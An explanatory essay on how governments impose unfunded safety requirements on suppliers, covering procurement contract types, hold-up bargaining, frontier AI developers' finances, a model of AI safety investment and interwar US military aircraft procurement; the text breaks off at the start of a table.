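# Government Customers Who Demand Safety Features from AI Developers They Do Not Fund

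## Who pays for development and who writes the requirements

In government procurement, a public body can pay for a product or for the work of developing one. When a ministry orders a thousand trucks from a catalogue, the manufacturer has already designed them with its own money, which it hopes to earn back across all its customers. If the ministry wants a truck that nobody makes, it has to find a firm willing to design it, and someone has to bear the loss if the design fails or the ministry changes its mind.

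The buyer usually writes the requirements for a product, even when someone else pays to develop it. They can include a crash standard or security test that no existing product meets. An *unfunded requirement* is a feature, test or standard that the buyer makes a condition of sale without paying separately for its development. Private customers set these too, but a supplier who dislikes their terms can usually sell to someone else, while a supplier to a government sometimes can't. Economists call a market a *monopsony* when it has only one buyer, or one so large that suppliers have few other places to sell. "Dominant buyer" is a looser, everyday term for such a customer. Combat aircraft are the usual example, because an American manufacturer can sell a new fighter only to the US government and the foreign governments it approves.

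In 2025 and 2026 the US government placed demands about safety and use on *frontier developers*, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The government is a small customer of at least one of them, and private money pays for most of what they build.

### Four ways for a government to carry the cost

Suppose an agency wants a new safeguard in a supplier's product, and both sides expect the development to cost $100 million.

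Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the agency pays the supplier's allowable costs as they arise, plus a fee, until the work is done or the money it set aside runs out. The supplier must make its best efforts but does not guarantee a working safeguard. Agencies use this form when the work is so uncertain that no sensible firm would quote a fixed price. The drawback for the agency is that the supplier has little reason to economise. The supplier, for its part, must let government auditors examine its accounts.

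A fixed-price development contract puts the risk of overruns on the supplier. If the agreed price is $100 million, a supplier who spends $150 million loses $50 million, and one who spends $80 million keeps $20 million. In the first case, the government has funded only two thirds of the safeguard, although on paper it funded all of it. Firms sometimes bid below their expected costs because they hope to recover the loss on later production orders. They then depend on the buyer to place those orders, an exposure economists call hold-up.

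US law also lets the Defense Department pay for prototypes through "other transactions", which are agreements outside the ordinary procurement regulations. If the team consists only of established defense contractors, at least a third of the money must usually come from non-federal sources, so the supplier in the example would have to find about $33 million itself. This requirement does not apply when a "nontraditional" contractor plays a significant part. A nontraditional contractor is roughly a firm that has not recently worked under the full federal cost accounting standards, which describes most commercial technology companies.

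The fourth and least visible route is through a defense contractor's overhead. Contractors do some research of their own choosing that no grant sponsors and no contract requires, which US rules call *independent research and development*. The contractor adds the cost to its overhead, along with rent and head-office salaries, and spreads the overhead over all its business. The government then pays a share through contracts whose price is based on the supplier's costs. If such contracts make up 80% of the base over which the firm spreads its overhead, the government repays about $80 million of a reasonable $100 million research bill. At 2%, it repays about $2 million. A firm that sells to the government only at catalogue prices gets no separate repayment, because those prices are not calculated from its overhead. The subsidy therefore shrinks as the government's share of the firm's business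 falls, and nearly vanishes when the government is one customer among thousands.

These routes make "unfunded" a matter of degree. A rough measure of what a requirement costs the supplier is:

net burden = development cost − direct payments − overhead repayment − extra profit from sales that the feature makes possible

The last term often determines the net burden. Suppose a software firm spends $100 million on a safeguard its government customer requires, and the government contributes nothing through direct payments or overhead. If banks and hospitals want the same safeguard and bring in $70 million of extra profit, the net burden is $30 million. If they bring in $120 million, the firm gains $20 million, which raises the question of why it had not already built the safeguard. If no other customer wants it, the firm has to recover the full $100 million from the price of its government sales,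 which it can do only if those sales are large or the agency accepts a much higher price. The measure also leaves out timing, since the firm has to spend the money before it knows which of the other terms will offset the cost.

### Why the rules for commercial products limit special demands

Software that is already on the market comes under a different regime. Since the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, US agencies have had to prefer products that already sell to the public, and to take them largely on the market's usual terms. These *commercial product rules* are in Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. They are the most common route for federal purchases of AI, according to Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government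 contracts?*

The rules are based on the idea that private customers have already tested the product and its price, so special government terms would mostly raise the price or drive away sellers who see no point in keeping separate accounts and product versions for a small share of their revenue. Part 12 therefore gives agencies only limited freedom to impose terms beyond what is customary in the market. The starting point is the vendor's standard licence, including its acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the product. An agency can ask for wider rights than other customers have, but the vendor must agree, and as Tillipman notes, the agency often has to give something more in return, so a requirement without funding fits poorly with this system.

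Part 12 also bars agencies from buying commercial products through cost-reimbursement contracts, the main way of paying for development. An agency that wants a large new safeguard in a commercial model therefore cannot dictate it or reimburse the vendor for building it. It can pay for a minor modification or pay a higher price.

The protection has gaps. Agencies can and must insert terms that a statute or an executive order requires in commercial contracts, which means that Congress or the president can do what a contracting officer cannot. An agency can also describe its need in such a way that only products with a certain feature qualify, and leave vendors to decide whether the sale is worth it. And it can choose another route. Tillipman goes through several of them:

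- Many agencies get AI as an upgrade to software they already license, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini. To change the AI terms they would have to reopen the whole enterprise agreement, so the commercial defaults tend to survive.
- Others order from the catalogue of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. They inherit the terms that GSA negotiated and can change little.
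- Negotiated procurement under Part 15 of the regulation gives an agency the most room within the regulation to write its own terms on use, data and transparency. It is slow and heavy on procedure, and agencies often avoid it for AI.
- Other transactions leave nearly everything to the negotiators. An agency can use that freedom to secure broad rights of use, and a developer can use it to write in restrictions.

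The GSA route matters because whoever writes the master agreement sets terms for many agencies at once.

Tillipman thinks the public debate wrongly focuses on whether companies may restrict the government. They plainly may if the contract allows it, but the same commercial terms leave the government short of audit rights, data protection and safeguards against lock-in. This legal point seems sound, though it establishes only what a vendor is entitled to refuse. Whether a vendor will refuse depends on its outside option, or what it would get without a deal, and assessing that requires looking at where its money comes from.

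### How frontier developers are financed

The best evidence is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. A week later, the company filed an amended version with its third-quarter results. Revenue for the quarter, which ended September 30, was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million, which the company attributed mostly to computing capacity bought at short notice.

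Investors have given Anthropic far more than it has used up. By June 30 it had raised $141.1 billion in capital, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), and it still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. The November share sale was to raise about $79.4 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Two of the largest investors, Amazon and Google, are also suppliers. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and Google has committed up to $40 billion, and that Anthropic has promised each of them more than $110 billion for cloud computing.

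Government contracts brought in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Financial Express's summary of the amended prospectus. Reuters, which saw an earlier draft, gave less than 1% of annual revenue in a report that Mint published as *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The two figures may cover different periods or count different contracts, and neither report makes clear whether they include sales that reach agencies through cloud platforms or other contractors. Still, 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $665 million. The five largest customers together accounted for about 25% of revenue over those months, so on average each bought more than twice as much as all government agencies combined.

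Government contracts have very quickly become small relative to Anthropic's revenue. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers, including Anthropic. That maximum was about 25% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue that year. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was taking in $200 million in a little over a day.

There is less evidence for OpenAI because the company has not gone public. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* describes documents, seen by the Wall Street Journal, in which OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue had risen by roughly half, to $10 billion, while its operating loss had grown to $10.9 billion. Published accounts of those documents don't give the share of revenue that came from government customers.

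| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Government share of revenue | under 2% (under 1% in an earlier draft; periods uncertain) | none reported |

*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, notes that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Their revenue figures are therefore not quite comparable. Their operating losses differ more clearly. OpenAI needs new money from investors to keep operating at its present rate, while Anthropic, for now, nearly covers its costs. A safeguard that brings in no sales is therefore a cost to shareholders at both companies, and at OpenAI it adds to losses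 that new investment already has to cover.

SpaceX told its prospective shareholders that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business, according to Mint. Anthropic, by contrast, warned investors less about losing government sales than about official action that could affect its commercial customers and partners. It had a recent example. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, and the company switched them off for every customer to comply. The department later lifted the restrictions. An agency that accounts for a tiny part of revenue is not a monopsonist, but it can still interrupt the rest of that revenue through powers unrelated to purchasing. Such an interruption matters all the more to Anthropic because it has about $895 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which it can meet only if commercial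 sales keep growing.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would not bend to business or political pressure. He said it was now in a stronger financial position to keep to that. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought the prospectus played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both are judgments about future conduct, but the accounts do show that Anthropic could lose its direct government revenue and remain solvent.

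### Three kinds of demand

Governments ask suppliers for quite different things under the heading of safety, and the cost falls in different places.

Some demands **add a safeguard**, such as an airbag in a car or a control in a computer system that keeps secret files from users without clearance. The four funding routes apply most directly to these demands, because somebody can pay for the engineering work. The safeguard may also make the product heavier, slower or more awkward to use, and a supplier with one product for all customers passes those drawbacks on to people who never asked for the change.

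Others require the supplier to **prove or disclose something**, by submitting to a test, obtaining a certificate, reporting incidents or opening its records. A firm that already has the safeguard may still face a large bill for showing that it works. It needs staff and documents, and it may have to delay a release until an evaluator finishes or reveal methods it would rather keep from rivals. These costs tend to recur, because a certificate describes one version of a product and software developers replace versions often. A single contract requirement can therefore become a standing expense, which a one-off development payment covers poorly.

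A government can also ask a developer to remove a restriction, in which case much of the arithmetic above no longer helps. Deleting a line from an acceptable use policy takes almost no engineering work. Removing a restriction from the software takes more, for example when a developer has trained a model to refuse certain requests or runs a classifier (a second program that screens what goes in and out), but the two sides are rarely arguing about the engineering. The developer may expect legal exposure, the loss of employees or customers, or harm to people outside the contract. Officials object to a private company deciding which lawful acts a government may perform with a tool it has bought. Money can settle an argument over who pays for an airbag, but it is much less likely to settle this one, because an agency's offer to cover the cost doesn't change a developer's belief that a use is wrong.

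The commercial product rules also affect the three kinds of demand differently. A vendor's restrictions on use are part of its standard terms, so the rules protect them by default and the agency has to bargain for an exception. An agency that wants an added safeguard or an extra disclosure is also asking for something unusual, even where the public would benefit and the vendor could easily afford it. Some demands are of more than one kind. An agency that wants a model to run on its own closed network is asking for new engineering, and if the developer normally watches for misuse through its own cloud, meeting the request also ends that monitoring.

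## How the bargaining works when the supplier has already paid

The money a supplier has spent on development is gone whether or not it wins the contract. If only one buyer has a use for the result, that buyer can offer little more than the cost of production, and the supplier will still do better by accepting than by refusing. This is called hold-up, and it doesn't require bad faith, since an official who bargains hard to save public money can cause it.

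### A product with one buyer

In a hypothetical example, a product is worth $100 million to its only buyer and costs $40 million to develop and another $40 million to make, so the project would create $20 million of value. If the buyer and supplier sign a contract before any work starts and split that gain evenly, the price is $90 million and each is $10 million better off.

Suppose the supplier develops the product first and negotiates afterwards. The 40 it spent on development no longer affects what either side would lose if the talks failed. A deal at this stage is worth 60, which is the product's value to the buyer minus the cost of making it. An even split gives each side 30, so the price is 70. The supplier has spent 80 in all and loses 10. A supplier that foresees this won't develop the product, and the buyer goes without something it would have been willing to buy for 90.

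The result changes if the supplier could sell the product to someone else instead, for 20 more than it costs to make. That 20 is its outside option, and the buyer has to offer at least as much before there is anything to share:

price = production cost + outside margin + ½ × (value to buyer − production cost − outside margin)

With these numbers the price is 40 + 20 + ½ × 40, or 80, and the supplier breaks even. The formula assumes that the supplier can fall back on the other sale while the talks are stalled. If taking that sale meant ending the talks for good, the buyer might ignore the supplier's threat to leave, because a price of 70 already gives the supplier a margin of 30 over production cost, more than the 20 from the other sale.

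Software is different again, because the supplier can sell a copy to a bank and still have one to sell to the government. The supplier earns the bank's 20 whatever the government does, so that income does not improve its bargaining position with the government, and the price stays at 70. But if the second copy costs nothing to make, the supplier now receives 90 against costs of 80, so the bank's purchase makes the project profitable. Hold-up is therefore a small danger for a developer whose general-purpose model already sells widely, and a larger one for work that only the government wants, such as adapting the model to a classified network.

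### When it pays to accept a requirement

Most of the disputes in government purchasing are about an extra feature in a product that already exists. A supplier that cares only about profit should accept an unfunded requirement when

contract margin + gain in other sales + penalty avoided ≥ cost of the feature + loss in other sales

All five terms are profits or costs over the same period. The contract margin is what the supplier earns from the government before paying for the feature, and the cost of the feature is what the supplier pays after any government contribution. Past development spending is not included, for the same reason that it did not affect the talks above.

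Two hypothetical suppliers each earn a 20% margin on all their sales. An agency wants a safeguard that would cost either supplier $30 million a year.

| $ million a year (invented) | Dependent supplier | Supplier with 1% government sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total sales | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Government sales | 800 | 100 |
| Margin on government sales | 160 | 20 |
| Margin on other sales | 40 | 1,980 |
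| Cost of the safeguard | 30 | 30 |
| Answer, if nothing else changes | accept | refuse |

The dependent supplier accepts the requirement easily, and would also accept a second, third and fourth of the same size. Together, the four would cut its government margin from $160 million a year to $40 million. If it had spent $600 million on development, hoping to earn that back over five years, it would recover only a third of the money, even though it was right to accept each requirement when it came. American aircraft makers had a similar problem between the world wars, when production orders did not repay what they had spent on designs.

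The second supplier's answer depends almost entirely on its other customers. If the safeguard raises its other sales by 1%, it gains $19.8 million, almost as much as the government contract brings in, and it should accept. If the safeguard annoys users and the supplier loses 1% of those sales, the agency would have to raise the contract margin from $20 million to nearly $50 million for the supplier to accept.

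The risk of a penalty can also change whether the supplier should accept. Suppose it thinks that refusing carries a 5% chance of an official measure that would eliminate a fifth of its other business for a year. The expected loss is again $19.8 million, so again it should accept, almost regardless of the contract's size. One such measure is a supply chain risk designation, which shuts a supplier out of government systems and can bar contractors from using its products in government work.

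The condition leaves out anything that a firm won't trade for money, which may include its restrictions on use. Even a dependent supplier's owners may prefer closing a division to building something they think is dangerous. The condition also treats the government's offer as fixed, but in practice the agency makes its own calculation.

### What strengthens the buyer

The product in the earlier example is worth 100, and its supplier again has no other customer. If a rival offers a substitute that would leave the buyer 30 better off after paying for it, the buyer won't accept a gain of less than 30 from the first supplier. That leaves only 30 of the original 60 to share, and the price falls from 70 to 55.

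*Switching costs* push the price back up. If the buyer would have to spend 20 on retraining staff and rebuilding its systems around the rival's product, the rival's offer is worth only 10 to it, and the price rises to 65. These costs usually grow after the first purchase. An agency that has spent two years building its software around one company's model has sunk costs too, and the supplier can now hold up the agency when the contract is due for renewal.

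A buyer also needs to be able to check that it got what it asked for. Suppose the dependent supplier in the table promises the $30 million safeguard and doesn't build it. If it would lose its whole $160 million margin when caught, a 19% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. The other supplier would save $30 million by cheating and risk only $20 million, so losing the contract would not deter it even if discovery were certain. A government that is a small customer therefore needs a further sanction, such as a legal penalty for false statements, or proof before it pays. Some safeguards are much harder to check than others. An inspector can see whether a car has an airbag, but may need weeks of testing to find out how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests.

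Finally, the supplier has to believe that the buyer would walk away. In the original example, where there is no rival, a buyer who walks away also loses 30, and a supplier who knows this may wait for the buyer to back down. A government that expects to buy many times may accept that loss once so that the next supplier believes it would walk away. The threat is weaker when other agencies would keep buying, or when the agency needs the product by a publicly known date.

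All this describes how to get more from a supplier who has agreed to negotiate. Companies with enough other business can decline to negotiate, and hard bargaining gives them a reason to do so.

In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023), a US military lawyer, calls his account of this choice "optimal buyer theory". He starts from social exchange theory, which explains why people and organisations enter and stay in relationships by what they expect to gain compared with their alternatives. In his version, the Defense Department is competing for suppliers who can choose their customers, and contract terms are part of what makes a customer worth having.

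He surveyed decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes and degrees of experience with defense work, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. On the whole, the firms regarded the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. They wanted contracts that they could negotiate, that came through quickly and that let them adjust the product as they learned more about the problem. Fixed requirements and regulations with no counterpart in commercial business put them off.

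The firms were willing to put up with a good deal, so this evidence doesn't go as far as showing that AI companies will leave if the government demands too much. Bowne also finished his thesis in February 2023, when the largest developers had far less commercial revenue than they do now, and a survey records what managers think of a customer, which may differ from what they do when offered a contract. His argument does add to the acceptance condition, because slow awards and unfamiliar rules reduce the contract margin just as a costly safeguard does. An agency that speeds up its purchasing can therefore ask for more safety at the same price.

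### Why firms invest without being paid

Defense companies regularly spend their own money developing weapons before they have a contract, in order to win work from a single customer. They would not do this if hold-up were the only consideration. One explanation is that the government deliberately pays them back later.

The Defense Department often buys specialised items that only one firm makes. *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* (Rogerson 1992) describes how the department then has to set a fair price from the expected cost of production, plus a profit determined by a complicated set of rules. *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (Rogerson 1989) argues that these rules have to allow more than the near-zero profit that would minimise today's price. Profit on production contracts is the prize for innovation, and without it firms would have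 little reason to compete with better designs.

The prize has to be large because most competitors lose. If four equally good firms each spend $40 million on a design and only one can win, each has a one-in-four chance, so the contest is worth entering only if the winner can expect a production margin of at least $160 million. (These figures are invented too.) Researchers can estimate such prizes from share prices, because investors will pay more for a firm's shares if they expect it to profit from a contract. Rogerson did this for twelve major aerospace projects and found that the prizes were large. The method measures what investors expected, so it would miss any later squeeze on the winner that they did not foresee.

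A second explanation is that unpaid research gives the government information. Lichtenberg's 1986 working paper, *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, examined design and technical competitions, in which an agency publishes its requirements, firms submit proposals, and the highest-scoring proposal usually wins. Three or four firms typically took part in a Defense Department competition, and each proposal commonly ran to between 23,000 and 38,000 pages. Lockheed told reporters that it had spent in the low hundreds of millions of dollars on research for a new fighter before it submitted its proposal in 1986.

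Lichtenberg compared a firm that spends its own money on a proposal with a job applicant who earns a degree partly to show employers that she is able. A degree works as a signal only if it is harder for less able people to get. A good proposal likewise identifies a capable firm only if weaker firms would have to spend more to produce one, and only if firms bear at least part of the cost. If the agency paid for every proposal in full, weak firms could afford to submit impressive ones. On this view, the government has a reason besides saving money to leave some of the development unfunded. It may still want to fund part of the work, because firms might otherwise do too little. Lichtenberg also considered the possibility that officials already know whom they want and hold the contest to satisfy Congress, in which case firms would still spend heavily unless they knew this too.

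To measure the effect, he followed 187 large companies from 1979 to 1984 and compared each one's own research spending with its government contracts and its other sales. A simple comparison could mislead, because contracts may prompt research but research may also win contracts. He therefore estimated each firm's expected government business from total government spending on the kinds of product it sold, since a single firm's research would have little influence on that total.

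- An extra dollar of government contracts went with 9.8 cents of additional company-funded research, against 2.3 cents for a dollar of other sales.
- For contracts awarded by competition the figure was about 42 cents. For the rest it was about 5 cents, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.
- Government contracts accounted for roughly 30% of the private research that sales of all kinds induced in 1984, up from about 20% in 1979.

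Lichtenberg's estimate implied that Defense Department contracts prompted $11.9 billion of private research in 1983, much more than companies officially reported. Defense and space contractors reported $3.9 billion of independent research and development that year, of which the government repaid $1.6 billion through overhead. The exact amount is uncertain because the 42-cent figure in particular has a wide margin of error, and all the data come from a rapid military build-up, when firms had unusually good reason to expect more orders. But the difference between competitive and other contracts fits his explanation well.

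More recent work suggests that the prospect of production contracts matters most. Cioaca (2025), in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to publicly traded firms and found that companies added their own money to government research contracts to secure production contracts they would not have to compete for. When the government announced a research contract, the winner's market value rose on average by 19 times the contract's potential revenue. Most of that benefit went to large firms that could do both the research and the manufacturing. The effect on companies' research has weakened over time, as policy changes have separated research contracts from the production orders that used to follow them.

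An agency that wants suppliers to pay for safety needs something valuable to award at the end. A defense contractor will risk its own money for a programme that may bring in orders for decades. The award would have to be enormous to persuade a company with as much commercial revenue as Anthropic to do the same.

### Promising to buy before the product exists

The direct remedy for hold-up is to settle the price before the supplier spends the money. In the first example, a binding promise to pay 90 for a product that meets an agreed specification leaves both sides 10 better off. The supplier still bears the risk that its design fails, but the buyer can no longer push the price down if the design succeeds. Economists call this promise an *advance purchase commitment*, or an advance market commitment when the buyer makes the same offer to any firm that qualifies.

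The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Manufacturers were reluctant to build factories to supply poor countries, which could not pay much and might press for even lower prices once the factories were built. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund that would add to what manufacturers received for the vaccine. In return, the manufacturers agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose in the long run, and the fund brought their payment up to $7 a dose for the first part of their supply.

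A manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to deliver. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each pledged 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15% of the target, so each could draw 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This would cover the extra $3.50 a dose on about 64 million of each company's 300 million doses, bringing its average price over the ten years to at most $4.25 a dose. The World Bank backed the donors' pledges, so the companies did not have to rely on six separate donors to pay on time.

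GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines for richer countries, so the scheme is better evidence that a purchase commitment can get factories built than that it can get a new product invented. A commitment to buy something new is harder to write because the buyer has to define success in advance. This is difficult for a vaccine and harder for an AI safeguard, which may be out of date by the time it passes the test. Congress also funds most of US agencies' work one year at a time, which makes a ten-year promise hard to make and gives suppliers reason to doubt it.

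### A model of safety investment by AI developers

The same difficulty can arise between an AI developer and its commercial customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) presents an economic model in which the developer pays for safety first and negotiates its fees afterwards. This is the same order of events as in hold-up, though the paper doesn't use that term.

In the model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its AI for customer service. The developer decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains with it over an access fee, adds safety training of its own if it wants to, and competes for consumers. When the AI gives bad advice or insults a customer, the firm that deployed it bears the cost. More training makes such accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. The developer gains from safety only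 because firms will pay more for a safer AI, and it gets only a share of that extra value in the bargaining.

This example applies Tsoy's formulas to invented numbers. There are 20 firms, and a unit of training data costs $1 million for everyone. Each firm wants the equivalent of 15 units of data suited to its own business. The developer's data is more general, so 25 units of it are as useful to each firm as 5 units of the firm's own data, and 100 units are as useful as 10. Bargaining divides the gains evenly.

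If the developer increases training from 25 units to 100, it spends another $75 million. Each of the 20 firms can then buy 5 fewer units, which saves them $100 million in total, so the extra training is worth doing. But the developer can recover only half of that saving, $50 million, through higher fees, so it stops at 25. The firms could all gain by contributing to the cost, but nothing in their separate negotiations leads them to do so.

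In this case, safety is the same either way because each firm makes up the difference to reach its 15 units. But it is wasteful for 20 firms to pay separately for training that the developer could have done once. Tsoy finds that competition generally drives the firms to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the developer may do less. The developer does more when customers pay a subscription than when they pay by the token, a small unit of text.

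Tsoy then compares three things a regulator could do.

Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety never reduce total safety in this model. If the regulator required 100 units from the developer in the example, the developer would lose $25 million and the firms would gain $50 million, but total safety would stay the same. It would rise only if the requirement exceeded 225 units, because only then would the developer's training be worth more than 15 units to each firm. A minimum for the products that firms deploy would raise safety as soon as it exceeded what they already do. In either case, a standard that is too strict can drive the developer out of the market or persuade firms not to use AI. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, where only one firm bought from the developer, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment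 of costs and its lack of explicit bargaining and competition.

Fines for accidents make safety more valuable to the firms, which raises investment, but they also reduce profits and may slow adoption. Moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer changes only the fee, because the developer passes the cost on.

**Subsidies** raise both investment and profits, at public expense. As long as the firms do some training of their own, a subsidy raises total safety only if it goes to them. A subsidy to the developer would still reduce the duplication, and the regulator could recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit. In the example, $25 million would be enough to make the developer willing to provide all 100 units, and the firms could pay that out of their $50 million in gains.

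The model has no government customer, and Tsoy does not test it on data. It covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, which many of the government's demands on frontier developers address. It also assumes that audits work perfectly and that the developer's reputation does not suffer when its AI misbehaves, although an extension allows for legal liability. Adding rival developers would lower the fees without changing the amount of safety training, provided that customers still found it costly to switch. The simplest result carries over most easily to government purchasing. A developer that has to pay the whole cost of a safeguard but can charge for only part of its value will build too little of it, even when its customers would have paid for more.

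## Military aircraft in the United States, 1919 to 1939

In the 1920s the US army and navy bought nearly all of the country's high-performance aircraft. They expected manufacturers to design new planes at a loss, and then often gave the production order to a competitor.

The industry was too weak to refuse the military's demands. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *American Aircraft Manufacturing Between the Wars*, 90% of wartime capacity disappeared within a year of the armistice. The military ordered no new aircraft until 1920, and surplus planes from the war flooded the market. By 1921 the industry employed about 4,000 people.

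Congress distrusted the manufacturers. In 1917 it had voted $640 million for aircraft, its largest appropriation up to that time, but the country got far fewer usable planes than it expected. When the contractors' wartime profits became public, Congress investigated and then required the military to award production orders by competitive bidding. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, warned in 1919 that companies would not stay long in an unprofitable business.

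Designers could not rely on patents either. In 1917 manufacturers had set up a patent pool, which soon held nearly 200 patents, according to the paper *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. Any firm, even one outside the pool, could use them free of charge on a military order.

### From specification to production order

A new military plane usually went through five steps.

1. The army or navy issued a specification, and firms replied with drawings, performance estimates and a price for a prototype. By 1922 the army's Air Service was supplying standard forms for weights and design characteristics, so that its engineers could compare one paper design directly with another, as General Aviation News (2020) recounts.
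2. The service chose two to four firms to build prototypes and flew them against each other. Firms regularly lost money at this stage.
3. It bought the rights to the winning design, for a fee that often fell short of the development cost.
4. It held a second competition for the production order. Firms that had played no part in the design could enter, and the lowest price nearly always won.
5. The designer handed its prototype to whichever firm had won the order, and that firm built the copies.

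Of the $22 million that the services spent on aircraft from 1920 to 1924, all but $3 million went through competitive bidding. Hanlon and Jaworski (2019), in *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry*, take this figure from Irving Holley's history of the period.

The designer was at a disadvantage in the second competition because it had to recover its losses on the prototype and its rivals did not. This was harsher than ordinary hold-up, in which the buyer still needs the supplier who did the work, because the government owned the design and could give it to any manufacturer.

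### The Curtiss scout

In 1923 the Curtiss company developed a scout plane for the navy under a $175,000 contract and lost $182,000 on it, so the design cost about $357,000. The navy then invited bids for 40 planes. Curtiss asked for $32,000 each, and the Glenn L. Martin company won with a bid of $23,000. These figures come from Jacob Vander Meulen's *The Politics of Aircraft* (1991).

Spread over 40 planes, the loss comes to $4,550 each, about half of the $9,000 gap between the bids. If Curtiss had written off the whole loss and bid $27,450, it would still have been $4,450 above Martin's bid, so its development costs can't fully explain why it lost the contract. Martin may have had lower costs, or it may have accepted a thin margin to keep its workers busy. The surviving figures don't show which.

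The navy nominally saved $360,000 by choosing Martin, almost exactly what the design had cost to develop. Martin complained that the prototype came without blueprints, but admitted that Curtiss's blueprints would have been no use in its own workshop. Martin's staff drew new ones, and the resulting plane performed worse than the original.

### What the services received

Martin had earlier sold the army an excellent prototype bomber at a loss, and in 1919 three other companies underbid it for the production order. Martin built 20 of the planes, also at a loss, and the army divided more than a hundred others among Curtiss, L.W.F. Engineering and Aeromarine. The bombers that reached the field varied so much in quality that they were practically different aircraft. Martin stopped developing the design and refused to deal with the army again until 1931. It could do without army orders partly because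 it could also sell to the navy.

(Hanlon and Jaworski call this bomber the MB-3 and say that Curtiss won an order for 200. They seem to have confused it with a fighter of that name designed by another company, Thomas-Morse. The mistake doesn't affect their statistics.)

In 1919 the Ordnance Engineering Company designed the Orenco D, which Vander Meulen considers the best fighter of its day. Curtiss won the contract to build 50, and the army had to destroy all of them as unsafe. By then Ordnance Engineering had gone into liquidation.

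In 1921, Thomas-Morse lost the production order for its own fighter to Boeing, which had little experience designing fighters, and Thomas-Morse never recovered. Boeing later designed the PW-9, one of the most successful fighters of the decade, so in that case at least, the order helped sustain a firm that went on to produce a better plane.

These episodes come mostly from historians who were explaining why the system failed. None of these historians counts how often a second manufacturer successfully built another firm's design, so the episodes are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it did. Building another firm's design was difficult because aircraft of the time depended heavily on handwork and on adjustments missing from the drawings, and the people who knew about them worked for the firm that had lost the order.

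Clement Keys, who ran Curtiss, said that his company and others had "curtailed their efforts" in response. The services tried to fill the gap by designing planes themselves, at the Naval Aircraft Factory in Philadelphia and the army's McCook Field in Ohio. That was also unsatisfactory, perhaps because it again separated design from manufacturing. It also made the industry's largest customer a competitor.

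### The Air Corps Act of 1926

By the mid-1920s, both the services and the manufacturers wanted to change the rules. A congressional committee recommended in 1925 that the government stop competing with private industry, and a board appointed by President Coolidge asked for long-term plans and steady appropriations instead of irregular orders.

The Air Corps Act of 1926 turned the army's air arm into the Air Corps and set out a five-year expansion, which was never fully achieved. Congress still insisted on competitive bidding, but procurement officers used a loophole in the wording of Section 10 to negotiate directly with the company that had designed the plane they wanted. From 1926 to 1934 the air arm bought $38 million worth of aircraft through negotiated contracts and $750,000 worth through competitive bids.

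A company with the best design in its class could now expect to build it. The act did not change patent law, and a company could not license or sell its new advantage to another manufacturer. The government did not start paying for development either, and manufacturers still funded most new designs themselves in the hope of an order. The act gave them a better chance of earning the money back, through the kind of production profit that Rogerson later described as a prize for innovation.

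### Did a right to the production order improve the planes?

Hanlon and Jaworski used the 1926 act as a natural experiment. Before the act, makers of airframes (aircraft without their engines) risked losing their designs to a rival. Engine makers did not, because the patent pool excluded engines and few other firms could build them. The act therefore changed the position of airframe makers but left engine makers' legal protection as it was.

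They judged progress by the performance of the machines because patent counts would have been a poor measure of it. They used reference books to collect data on nearly all the important American military airframes introduced between 1918 and 1935, and on the engines that powered them, and compared them with British ones. Their main analysis covers fighters and bombers. For airframes they used top speed and *wing loading* (the plane's weight divided by its wing area), which tended to rise as designers improved lift and reduced drag. For engines they used horsepower per unit of weight, of cylinder volume and of frontal area. They then estimated how fast each measure improved before and after 1926.

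| Average change per year in American designs | Before 1926 | After 1926 |
| --- | --- | --- |
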